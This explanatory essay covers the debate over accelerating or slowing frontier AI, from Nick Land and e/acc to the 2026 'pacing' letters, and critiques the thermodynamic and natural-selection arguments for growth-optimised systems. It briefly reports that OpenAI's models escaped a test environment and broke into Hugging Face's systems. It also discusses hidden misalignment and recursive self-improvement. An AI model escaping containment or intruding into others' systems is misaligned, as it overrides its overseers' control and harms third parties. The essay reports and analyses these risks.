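# Speeding up or slowing down AI, and whether growth decides the future

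## What do the two sides disagree about?

The two sides disagree about how quickly companies and governments should improve the most capable AI systems. Accelerationists want advanced AI to arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Their opponents want a slowdown, which can mean any deliberate reduction in how fast the best systems improve, from a few weeks' delay before a training run to a permanent ban. Both sides think their approach makes a good future more likely. The debate started among philosophers and on internet forums, and by late 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories, members of the US Congress and the president had joined it.

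Some accelerationists base their case for speed partly on the claim that physics and competition favour growth-optimised systems. These are lineages, firms, states or AIs that put their resources into getting more resources and making more of themselves. These accelerationists argue that such systems will control the future whatever anyone wants. Many others never mention this and instead talk about curing disease or competing with China.

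### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone survived, but a war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, but the word has recently become ambiguous. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that "super intelligence", or SI, is also the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so a presidential speech defending SI may be about ordinary chatbots.

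Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as a gap between those intentions and the system's goals or behaviour, which may stay hidden until the system gets more autonomy or capability. This makes misalignment hard to test for, because a system can look fine at every stage where a mistake would still do little harm.

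The two sides also disagree about AI that speeds up AI research. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable. According to Nolan, it also reported that Claude was already writing the large majority of the company's code. If each generation of AI builds the next one faster than people could, progress compounds, and an early error in alignment might compound too. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

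### Where acceleration came from

The oldest ideas in this debate come from Nick Land, an English philosopher. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona's account of how tech billionaires later embraced Land, opens with that line. According to Epoch Magazine's summary, Land's essay "Meltdown", from the same year, described markets, intelligence and machinery combining until capitalism became an inhuman system that ran on its own.

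In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and the process runs away. He contrasts this with a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to bring a room back to its set temperature. Capitalism, in his account, has no purpose outside itself. It "grows in order to grow", and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master", with no promise that humans will benefit. When Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build an anti-capitalist version of accelerationism in 2013, Land dismissed the attempt, arguing that anything able to keep feeding acceleration just is capital.

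Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is much more cheerful. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and three other pseudonymous writers joined him in the founding newsletter. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put much effort into AI risk. Verdon admits that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, but well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. The movement builds on Land's picture of runaway capital. It adds a thermodynamic argument, which Verdon took from the physicist Jeremy England, and promises larger and smarter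 civilisations.

Andreessen, who co-created an early web browser and now runs a venture capital firm, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. The manifesto, about 5,200 words long, praises technology and free markets and lists Land among its patron saints. Andreessen wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that could have been averted by an AI that was never allowed to exist "a form of murder".

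### Three claims that travel together

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as beff, mixes a prediction, a value judgement and a strategy without distinguishing them. He predicts that growth-optimised systems will dominate, because the universe favours matter that captures more energy and copies itself better. He also says people should side with those systems. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so our successors need not be human. Finally, he recommends speeding the process up and letting markets experiment with each new technology, because regulators work from crude models and suppress the variety that adaptation depends on.

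A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

The two sides can make similar predictions and still give opposite advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, wrote in early December 2026 that "very strong forces" would push a world with superintelligence towards handing the future over to AI, which is close to Verdon's forecast. But Mowshowitz opposes the handover, and thinks that without a good plan for avoiding it, people would be foolish to keep trying to build superintelligence.

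Someone can support speeding up AI without believing that growth-optimised systems will succeed or that they are desirable. Andreessen's argument about lost lives, for example, depends only on AI preventing many deaths and on speed not causing more deaths than it prevents.

Someone could accept the value judgement that a civilisation of machines would be a worthy heir to humanity and still want to go slowly. Verdon tells readers in his notes not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, clever systems with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. Anyone who shares his values but doubts that forecast has a strong reason to go slowly and find out which kind of system the laboratories are building before it takes over.

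So each claim needs its own test. Errors in the physics behind the prediction would not refute Andreessen's argument, and even if the physics is right, it does not follow that people should welcome the predicted outcome.

### Where slowdown came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. The subject stayed within a small online community until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The New Atlantis compares the support it received from wealthy technologists in those years, roughly, to a financier's support for the arts.

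In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. Two months later, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement that warned of a risk of extinction from AI but did not ask anyone to stop developing it.

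The demands then split. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for a ban in 2025, and over 50,000 people endorsed another Future of Life Institute letter, this one calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported. People inside the laboratories settled on much milder demands.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in late July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and the count soon passed 1,200. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Their only request was that the US government support an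 international effort to develop these tools, and they did not ask anyone to slow down now. They argued that each company and country faces too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so someone has to design a way to slow down together before it is needed.

The letter's drafters chose the word "pacing" carefully. It means a managed slowdown that lets safety work keep up with capability, whereas a pause stops development for a time. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credited the drafters with distinguishing pacing from pauses and shutdowns, and preparation from action. Both distinctions let people sign who would have refused anything stronger, so the 1,200 signatures are weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown.

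### From a ban to full speed

Most of the serious positions fit, a little roughly, on a line:

1. Ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently and halt advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
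2. Pause. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is the standard case: stop for a fixed time, write the safety rules, then decide.
3. Pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants laboratories to continue under laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
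4. Accelerate selectively. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc: speed up the technologies that protect people more than they help attackers.
5. Go as fast as possible. Verdon wants governments to leave AI to competing firms and free experiment.

People can combine views from both sides, so it is wrong to place them on a line with two camps at the ends and some moderates in between. Buterin's proposal concerns which technologies should advance, so a person could support both it and a ban on superintelligence. Bayeslord, another of e/acc's founders, has said repeatedly that he supports work on alignment. Amodei argues like an accelerationist for whole paragraphs at a time. Even in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay in which he first asked for a slower pace, he predicts that AI could cure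 most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later.

The people who signed in July also disagree with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

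Whether a person sides with Amodei or Casar depends mainly on whether they think anyone can build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks so, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Casar speaks of AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful answer instead of arguing for it. That is a fair complaint about the opening of Amodei's essay, since the rest of his case depends on that answer.

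Amodei and President Trump disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, though both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The dispute in late 2026

Trump opposes slowing AI down. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters in September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and said that people who want brakes want to stop American progress while the country leads China "by a lot". He has also said that the only guardrail the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

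He repeated the refusal on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but reports of the key sentence differ. In Hürriyet Daily News, he opposes any "globalist" regulation that would stifle AI. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, he opposes any "robust" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still sign strong domestic ones. In both reports, he calls AI "almost completely good" with some bad elements that need careful management.

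His government's actions have been more mixed than his slogans. According to Nolan, in the two months before the July letter it restricted the release of several leading models, and Anthropic had to suspend two of them for some weeks to comply with export controls. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. These measures slow AI in a sense, though the chip rule is aimed at a rival.

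The laboratory heads have moved toward pacing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman of OpenAI a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the Hugging Face break-in he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defenses. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since published a record of how well its base models predict text, and suggested using this measure as a gauge for pacing.

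Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November. One of his proposals is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Critics on the cautious side objected to the plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that nobody can reliably determine what a given model might do later, so case-by-case approval could lead to dangerous work being officially approved.

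There was little movement in Congress. In September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that lawmakers were divided and unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, liked much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic meant it, because the one federal bill the company had backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. In comments that Common Dreams reprinted, he proposed testing this by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

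## Do the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that grow and copy themselves?

The physics in e/acc rests on one claim by Verdon, writing as beff, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted itself to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. He means that these futures are literally more probable. From this he argues that life replicates because more copies use up free energy faster, which is "more optimal" in thermodynamic terms. He treats evolution as a special case of the same principle and intelligence as a version that works on shorter timescales. Firms and states, in his account, are "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources.

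Verdon relies on Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which England developed at MIT. It holds that driven matter can tend towards arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating energy. England's theory does contain exponentials that connect probability with dissipation, but the connection is much narrower than the one Verdon needs.

### Entropy, free energy, baths and drives

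Entropy measures how many arrangements of molecules fit a description. Far more arrangements fit "air fills the room" than "all the air is in one corner". Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, usually multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. The figures below use units in which that constant is one, so entropy is a plain number. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

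Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. A charged battery has some, and so does sugar in air. A bucket of water at room temperature holds a lot of energy, but almost none of it is free. Dissipation turns free energy into heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by the amount of heat divided by their temperature.

England's theory concerns matter in a heat bath, usually with an external drive acting on it. A heat bath is anything big enough to take in heat without getting noticeably warmer, like the sea around a jellyfish. An external drive does work on a system from outside, in a pattern that changes over time. A hand pushing a swing is a drive, and physicists can treat sunlight falling on a pond as one.

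### Crooks's relation

The laws of motion for individual atoms work equally well forwards and backwards. In principle, then, a broken egg could reassemble itself if every atom in the egg, the floor and the air happened to move the right way. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a relation that states how unlikely such a reversal is. In the form that Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use, it reads:

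probability of the reverse path ÷ probability of the forward path = e^(−Q/T)

Here Q is the heat the forward path releases into the bath, and T is the bath's temperature. The reverse path begins where the forward path ended, with every particle's velocity flipped and any drive running backwards.

If a process adds 10 units of entropy to the bath, its reverse is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely. If it adds 20, the factor is nearly 500 million. This is where the "exponentially" in Verdon's claim comes from. (He calls the result a "fluctuation dissipation theorem", which is the name of an older theorem about small disturbances near equilibrium.)

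But the relation compares a process with its own reverse. Someone who knows how much heat a breaking egg gives off can work out how unlikely it is to unbreak, but not whether it will break or whether it is more likely to break than to hatch. Verdon needs to compare two different futures, which takes further steps.

### What copying must cost

England's first step was to apply the relation to things that copy themselves. This requires a way to tell when a copy exists, because atoms aren't labelled as parts of a bacterium. In the draft *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) suggests a thought experiment in which a microbiologist looks at every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and counts the healthy *E. coli* in each one. Every arrangement then belongs to a group, such as "one bacterium plus food" or "two bacteria and less food". Averaging Crooks's relation over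 all the paths between two groups gives an inequality in which the total entropy produced on the way from the first group to the second is at least the logarithm of the ratio of the forward probability to the reverse probability.

Suppose each replicator makes a copy of itself at rate g, and turns back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ. Over a short time τ the forward probability is about gτ and the reverse probability about δτ. The time cancels, which leaves the bound in England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, the published version:

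Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

The first term is the entropy that the released heat adds to the bath, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. If copying is 1,000 times faster than reversal, the minimum on the right-hand side is ln(1,000), about 6.9. If copying is a million times faster, the minimum only doubles, to 13.8. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum falls to zero only when g equals δ and there is no net growth. The heat must come from energy stored in the ingredients or from work done by a drive.

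England's best-known example is *E. coli*, which can divide in about 20 minutes. Nobody can measure how often a bacterium turns back into broth and oxygen, so he used a more probable event instead, the spontaneous breaking of all the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds that hold its proteins together. From this he calculated the minimum heat that one division must produce and compared it with measurements. According to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, the bacterium produces at most about six times that minimum. The 2012 draft had put the ratio below three.

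The draft also compares two kinds of molecule. Researchers had built an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years before it breaks down. England put the minimum heat for this at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies around 10, so the copying is possible. DNA lasts tens of millions of years. If it copied itself as quickly by the same reaction, the minimum would be 16, more than the reaction can supply. The minimum heat for copying at a given speed is therefore higher for a longer-lasting molecule, which fits the view that RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

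As this example shows, the bound can rule out a replicator that is fast, durable and wastes little energy, but it gives no reason to expect that replicators will exist or that existing ones will speed up. Nor does it imply that a replicator benefits from wasting more than the minimum, even a hundred times more.

### Does the bound constrain real organisms?

Even as a statement about how much dissipation replication requires, the bound is weaker than it looks. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that it does not limit the growth and decay rates that biologists measure. He works within the same branch of physics as England and is disputing one application of the theory.

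His plainest objection concerns δ, which in the derivation is the rate of exact reversal, where a cell takes back its carbon dioxide and turns back into sugar and oxygen. Bacteria leave waste behind when they die, so their deaths aren't exact reversals. Around 5 in 10,000 cells die per generation, and with that death rate in place of δ, the bound requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that a dividing *E. coli* produces 330 billion. The bound for building an entire bacterium is even lower than the roughly 20 units produced by breaking down a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel.

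England assumed that exact reversal is always slower than ordinary decay, so that a measured decay rate could safely be used in its place. Kolchinsky replies that no law guarantees this. RNA can be a counterexample. If the solution contains enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, the reaction can run backwards at about a minute per nucleotide, whereas ordinary breakdown takes about four years.

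His more basic objection concerns a molecule that can copy itself from an ingredient and can also fall apart into that ingredient on its own. Thermodynamics requires the ratio of the rate of copying to the rate of un-copying to equal the ratio of the rate of spontaneous assembly to the rate of spontaneous collapse. So if most of the molecules disappear by collapsing on their own, most must also appear by assembling on their own, and then they aren't really replicating. A replicator therefore can't both multiply and revert to its ingredients at steady rates per molecule, but the usual reading of the bound assumes that it does.

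If he is right, no universal law connects how fast organisms grow with how much energy they dissipate, and the part of England's work that deals directly with self-copying gives Verdon's argument very little support.

### Comparing two futures

England's second step comes closer to what Verdon needs. Perunov and colleagues start a system in one condition, A, drive it for a fixed time, and ask whether it is more likely to end in condition B or condition C. Dividing one version of Crooks's relation by another gives a formula with four parts:

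ln(probability of B ÷ probability of C) = difference in internal entropy + difference in the logarithm of the return probability + difference in average heat released − difference in fluctuations

Internal entropy is familiar from ordinary thermodynamics. If more arrangements of atoms count as B than as C, B is more likely, other things being equal, so this term usually favours disorder.

The return probability is the chance of getting back to A in the same amount of time. A higher return probability makes an outcome likelier. A high barrier between two states slows movement in both directions, so states that are hard to return from tend to be hard to reach.

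The next quantity is the heat released along the way, divided by temperature. A system can give off heat by falling to a state of lower energy, as anything does when it cools. A driven system can also absorb work from the drive and release it as heat. Some arrangements absorb much more than others, just as a swing takes up energy only from pushes that match its rhythm. This is the first part of the theory that favours matter that is good at capturing energy.

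Fluctuations in the heat released reduce that bonus. If two routes release the same heat on average, the steadier one gets the larger bonus. The paper therefore states explicitly that maximising average dissipation alone does not identify the likely outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B and C are equally disordered, equally easy to return from and equally steady, but forming B releases 10 more units of heat than forming C. B is then about 22,000 times likelier, as Verdon would expect. But if B is behind a higher barrier, so that the chance of returning from it is e^15 times smaller, the total becomes 10 − 15 = −5, and C is about 150 times likelier.

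Stored energy can also cancel the bonus. Suppose B absorbs 10 more units of work than C but stores 12 more units of energy in its structure. Because energy is conserved, forming B releases 2 units less heat than forming C, so C is about seven times as likely as B. A living cell has all of B's disadvantages because it is orderly, hard to assemble from scratch, and full of molecules that store energy.

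So whether dissipation outweighs the other terms depends on their sizes, which nobody can calculate for anything as complicated as a cell, let alone a company or a country. The paper acknowledges that finding the return probabilities requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, at which point "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". It avoids part of this difficulty by averaging only over likely paths, but the return probabilities remain in the formula.

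### A particle that hops

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the formula with a particle and three resting places in a row. The particle starts in the middle, with equal barriers on either side. With no drive, it is equally likely to hop left or right. They then drive the system by making the energy of the left-hand place and the height of its barrier rise and fall together rapidly, while everything on the right stays fixed. The left-hand place and its barrier move by the same amount, so returning to the middle is always as hard from the left as from the right.

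The particle is now more likely to hop left, because it can do so when the barrier is low. If the barrier's average height is 8 times the temperature, the hop to the left is about 55 times as fast as the hop to the right when the barrier is lowest, and about 11 times as fast over a full cycle. Leftward hops at the lowest point also release 4 units of entropy into the bath, while hops to the right release none. The faster direction is therefore the one that releases more entropy, as the formula predicts.

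The paper acknowledges that its result depends on a contrived setup, in which the drive is arranged so that the return probabilities stay equal. It also shows that a driven system can give off heat in "futile cycles", which return it to where it started. However much heat a system dissipates this way, no outcome becomes more probable, because the average and the fluctuations of the heat rise together and their effects cancel.

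This argument doesn't involve copying. Perunov, Marsland and England stress that they predict adaptation whether or not anything in the system can reproduce. In the published version of their paper (2016), they add an example with two types of replicator growing side by side, and find the same link between likely outcomes and past dissipation. But replication is only one of many ways to meet the formula's conditions. Verdon himself added the step from "matter may come to absorb energy well" to "this explains why life seeks to replicate".

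### Tests and England's caveat

Simulations have shown the effect in slightly more complex systems. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017) describes a simulation of particles that jostle at random in a fluid, react with one another to form different structures, and are pushed back and forth by a force at a fixed frequency. The particles began to form structures that resonated at that frequency. These structures absorbed more work than others did, which was key to their persistence.

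That is good evidence that dissipative adaptation can happen, but it comes from a toy chemistry driven at a single steady rhythm, with structures capable of matching that rhythm. The simulation can't show how often natural systems meet those conditions. The paper rightly claims only that its results are "consistent with" the proposed mechanism.

England has also been modest about the idea, at least in his technical writing. In his overview *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), he calls it a "hypothesized mechanism" and warns that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". His argument concerns the heat that a system released on the way to its present state, and a system that absorbed a lot of energy in the past may not be able to absorb any now. For example, a wine glass vibrates strongly when someone sings the right note at it,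 and absorbs more and more energy until it shatters. England writes that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

This caveat seriously weakens the e/acc reading. Verdon wants to accelerate towards the limit of an adaptive process that captures ever more free energy, but England's formula is just as compatible with a system that consumes energy rapidly for a while and then collapses.

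### From the flask to the cosmos

Verdon applies this theory to the universe, which is strange because the dissipation bonus comes from a drive doing work on the system from outside, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that does work on it. Cosmologists can treat the horizon beyond which light will never reach us as a very cold heat bath, so a bath of sorts may exist. But as Perunov and colleagues note, a system without a drive can release heat only by falling to lower energy. That leaves ordinary thermodynamics, in which the universe gradually uses up its free energy, and the second law doesn't determine whether living things will use much of it.

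Even if futures with more entropy were favoured, those futures would be the ones dominated by black holes. The entropy of a black hole grows with the square of its mass, and a black hole as heavy as the Sun has an entropy of about 10^77, against roughly 10^58 for the Sun itself. By England's estimate, one division of *E. coli* produces about 3.3 × 10^11 units of entropy. Dropping the bacterium's 0.3 picograms of dry matter into a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun would produce around 3 × 10^32 units, about a billion trillion times more.

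Even a civilisation that spread across the galaxy and ran every machine it could build would produce less entropy from its matter than it could by throwing all of it into the nearest black hole. Entropy production therefore can't be the reason to expect a universe full of life, because life adds very little to the total.

An obvious and correct reply is that matter doesn't just fall into black holes. Planets stay in their orbits, and getting them out takes effort. But accepting this means accepting the main point, that what happens depends on barriers and on the routes open to matter, and the size of the final entropy increase is a poor guide to it.

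The claim is no better supported on the scale of a planet. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of energy in the infrared, emitting about twenty infrared photons for every photon of sunlight. That conversion produces most of the entropy, and it happens whether the light lands on a leaf or a rock. A plant stores a little of the energy in sugar, but that energy also becomes heat later, in the plant, in whatever eats it or in a fire.

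Life does change the total somewhat. A dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, and living things have altered the atmosphere. But there is no sign that a planet needs life to dissipate energy well. Per square metre, the lifeless Moon turns more sunlight into heat than the Earth does. The Moon absorbs nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it, while the Earth absorbs about seven-tenths because clouds and ice reflect the rest.

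### Does it work for smaller systems?

A defender of England's theory can fairly object that these examples are badly chosen. If the system is a whole planet, the light will strike something and become heat whatever the surface is like, so no arrangement of matter gains much by absorbing it. But if the system is a thin layer of clear water, most of the light passes straight through, and molecules that happened to form a pigment would capture energy that would otherwise escape. The theory gives the pigment an advantage over clear water if it isn't too hard to make or too rich in stored energy. There are a huge number of possible systems, and this advantage might matter in some of them, including the places where life began.

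I think the reply succeeds, and England's theory may well prove useful to people who study the origin of life or design materials that assemble themselves. But it doesn't support the e/acc claim, because the principle holds only for some well-chosen chemical systems, once a chemist has checked the energies and barriers. Verdon needs a principle that holds for the cosmos, or at least for civilisations, without checking each case. To extend the local version to firms and states, he would have to specify the heat bath, the external drive and the chance of reversal for each, and his notes don't attempt this.

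### Maximum power and maximum entropy production

People often connect the e/acc argument with two older ideas. Neither follows from Crooks's relation, so each should be judged on its own evidence.

In 1922 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and chemist, proposed that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use energy faster, as long as unused energy is available. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that prevail get the most useful work per unit of time, even if that makes them less efficient. The principle remains a hypothesis in ecology. It is plausible when organisms are short of energy, but less so when they are short of water, nitrogen or places to hide.

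Maximum entropy production is the hypothesis that a physical system with several possible steady patterns of flow settles into the one that produces entropy fastest. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge, an Australian physicist, used it in a simple climate model and got a realistic spread of temperatures between the equator and the poles. Several physicists have since tried to derive the principle from more basic laws, but no derivation has won general acceptance, and physicists still dispute whether it is more than a useful rule of thumb. It can't hold everywhere in any simple form, because close to equilibrium a theorem of Ilya Prigogine's gives the opposite result, that steady states produce as little entropy as their constraints allow. England notes that his own mechanism reduces to something compatible with Prigogine's theorem in that case.

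The two hypotheses can also contradict each other. A battery delivers the most power to a motor when the motor's resistance matches the battery's own. But it runs down fastest, and so produces entropy fastest, when a wire connects its terminals directly, which leaves the motor with no power. A claim that nature favours energy use is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether that means delivering power or producing entropy.

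Verdon writes in one part of his notes that the favoured futures turn free energy into entropy, and in another that the favoured civilisations turn it into "utility". The second version is much more attractive and closer to Lotka's principle. But that principle works through competition between organisms that inherit their traits, so the case for it depends on how selection works among living things, firms and machines, which can't be derived from the laws of thermodynamics.

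## Will the fastest-growing systems outcompete all others?

Some systems put all their resources into growth, and they compete with others that spend part of theirs on comfort, art or helping strangers. If both kinds pass on their habits, the systems that only grow will eventually hold most of the world's resources. This is the selection argument, and someone could accept it while rejecting everything Verdon wrote about entropy.

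In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection to AI. He lists three: individuals have to vary, later versions have to resemble earlier ones, and different variants have to spread at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to web browsers as well as bacteria.

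A claim about who will own the future requires the difference in growth to come from something that descendants inherit. A family that strikes oil under its farm gets rich quickly, but its grandchildren have no special talent for finding oil, so their fortune soon grows like anyone else's. Competition also has to last long enough for a small difference in growth to add up.

### A small lead and a long time

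Suppose one lineage starts with 1 percent of all resources and grows at 10 percent a year. Everyone else starts with 99 percent and grows at 8 percent. After t years the ratio between them is:

fast ÷ slow = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.02t)

The two lineages are equal when e^(0.02t) reaches 99, so t is ln(99) ÷ 0.02, or about 230 years. This treats growth as continuous; with annual compounding, it would take about 250 years. After another 230 years, the fast lineage has 99 percent of the total. Even a lineage that begins with one part in 10,000 needs only about twice as long to draw level.

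The gap of two percentage points could come from a modest difference in taste. Both lineages might earn 10 percent a year on what they own, while the slower one spends 2 percent of its wealth each year on holidays and concerts. The argument worries even people who have no interest in economics because it seems to threaten anything that costs money without earning it back.

But the time it takes to catch up depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. It is 460 years if the gap is one percentage point and 4,600 years if it is a tenth of a point.

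If the gap in growth rates closes, the fast lineage may never take over. If the slow lineage learns the fast one's methods after 100 years, the fast lineage's share stops rising at about 7 percent. If the gap halves every 50 years, the share never gets much above 4 percent. A lineage that starts with a 1 percent share draws level only when its yearly leads in growth rate add up to 460 percentage points, however long that takes.

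A lineage can also lose share while getting richer. By the time the two lineages are equal, the slow one has become nearly 100 million times richer. No economy on a single planet could grow that much in anything physical, so the calculation would stop applying long before then. If growth stopped for everyone at once, the shares would freeze, but the fast lineage would win sooner if it began buying or seizing what the slow one owned. Small differences in growth rate can therefore matter enormously, but the outcome may depend on what happens when resources run short.

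### What Fisher's theorem promises

Verdon connects selection to economic policy through a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of any group of organisms changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely fitness differs among them. He concludes that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability", and on this basis he prefers markets to regulators.

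A version of this holds exactly for the two lineages above. As long as each keeps its own growth rate, the average rate rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates. At first that is only 0.0004 percentage points a year, because the slow lineage holds nearly all the resources. When the two hold equal resources, it is 0.01 points a year. The rise then slows, and stops when the slow lineage has become negligible, because selection uses up the variety that drives it. An economy that let its winners take everything would end up with very little of the variance Verdon wants to preserve, unless something kept supplying new competitors.

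Fisher's own theorem is narrower. On the usual modern reading, which comes from the geneticist George Price, it covers only the change in average fitness that natural selection causes directly by making some genes more common. That change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation due to genes whose separate effects add up. Differences due to luck don't count. The theorem also leaves out changes in the environment, and Fisher expected a worsening environment to cancel much of the gain.

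Competitors are part of one another's environment. Suppose honest firms grow at 8 percent a year in a market without cheats, and a cheat always grows two points faster than an honest firm. But cheating drives customers away from the whole market, and if every firm cheats, they all grow six points more slowly. Cheats then spread just as the fast lineage did, and average growth falls from 8 percent to 4 (8 + 2 − 6). At every moment selection raises the average, as Fisher's theorem implies, but the damage that the new cheats do to everyone lowers it by three times as much. If the damage were 12 points, the cheats would still take over, but they would end up shrinking by 2 percent a year.

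So the theorem gives no general reason to expect unregulated competition to make a civilisation more capable. Hendrycks also cites the theorem and draws a worrying conclusion from it. He expects companies to build many different AI agents, and he thinks this variety will make the whole population of AIs better at adapting and spreading.

### Settlers who can never stop

Selection is most likely to shape the outcome where nobody can enforce rules, such as at the edge of an expanding civilisation in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models colonies that build up resources at one star and then launch "seeds", craft that found new colonies at others. He assumes that the colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony makes its own decisions, that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, and that the expansion continues for a very long time.

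Suppose each colony at the leading edge has, on average, two successors that survive. Some colonists can then launch earlier or aim further away, lose more of their craft, and still leave enough descendants to pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This repeats until colonies at the front have no surplus left, and each has on average one surviving successor, however many craft it launches. A colony might turn the wealth of a whole star system into a million craft and lose all but one of them. Settlers who would rather stay and enjoy their star can do so, but they will no longer be at the front.

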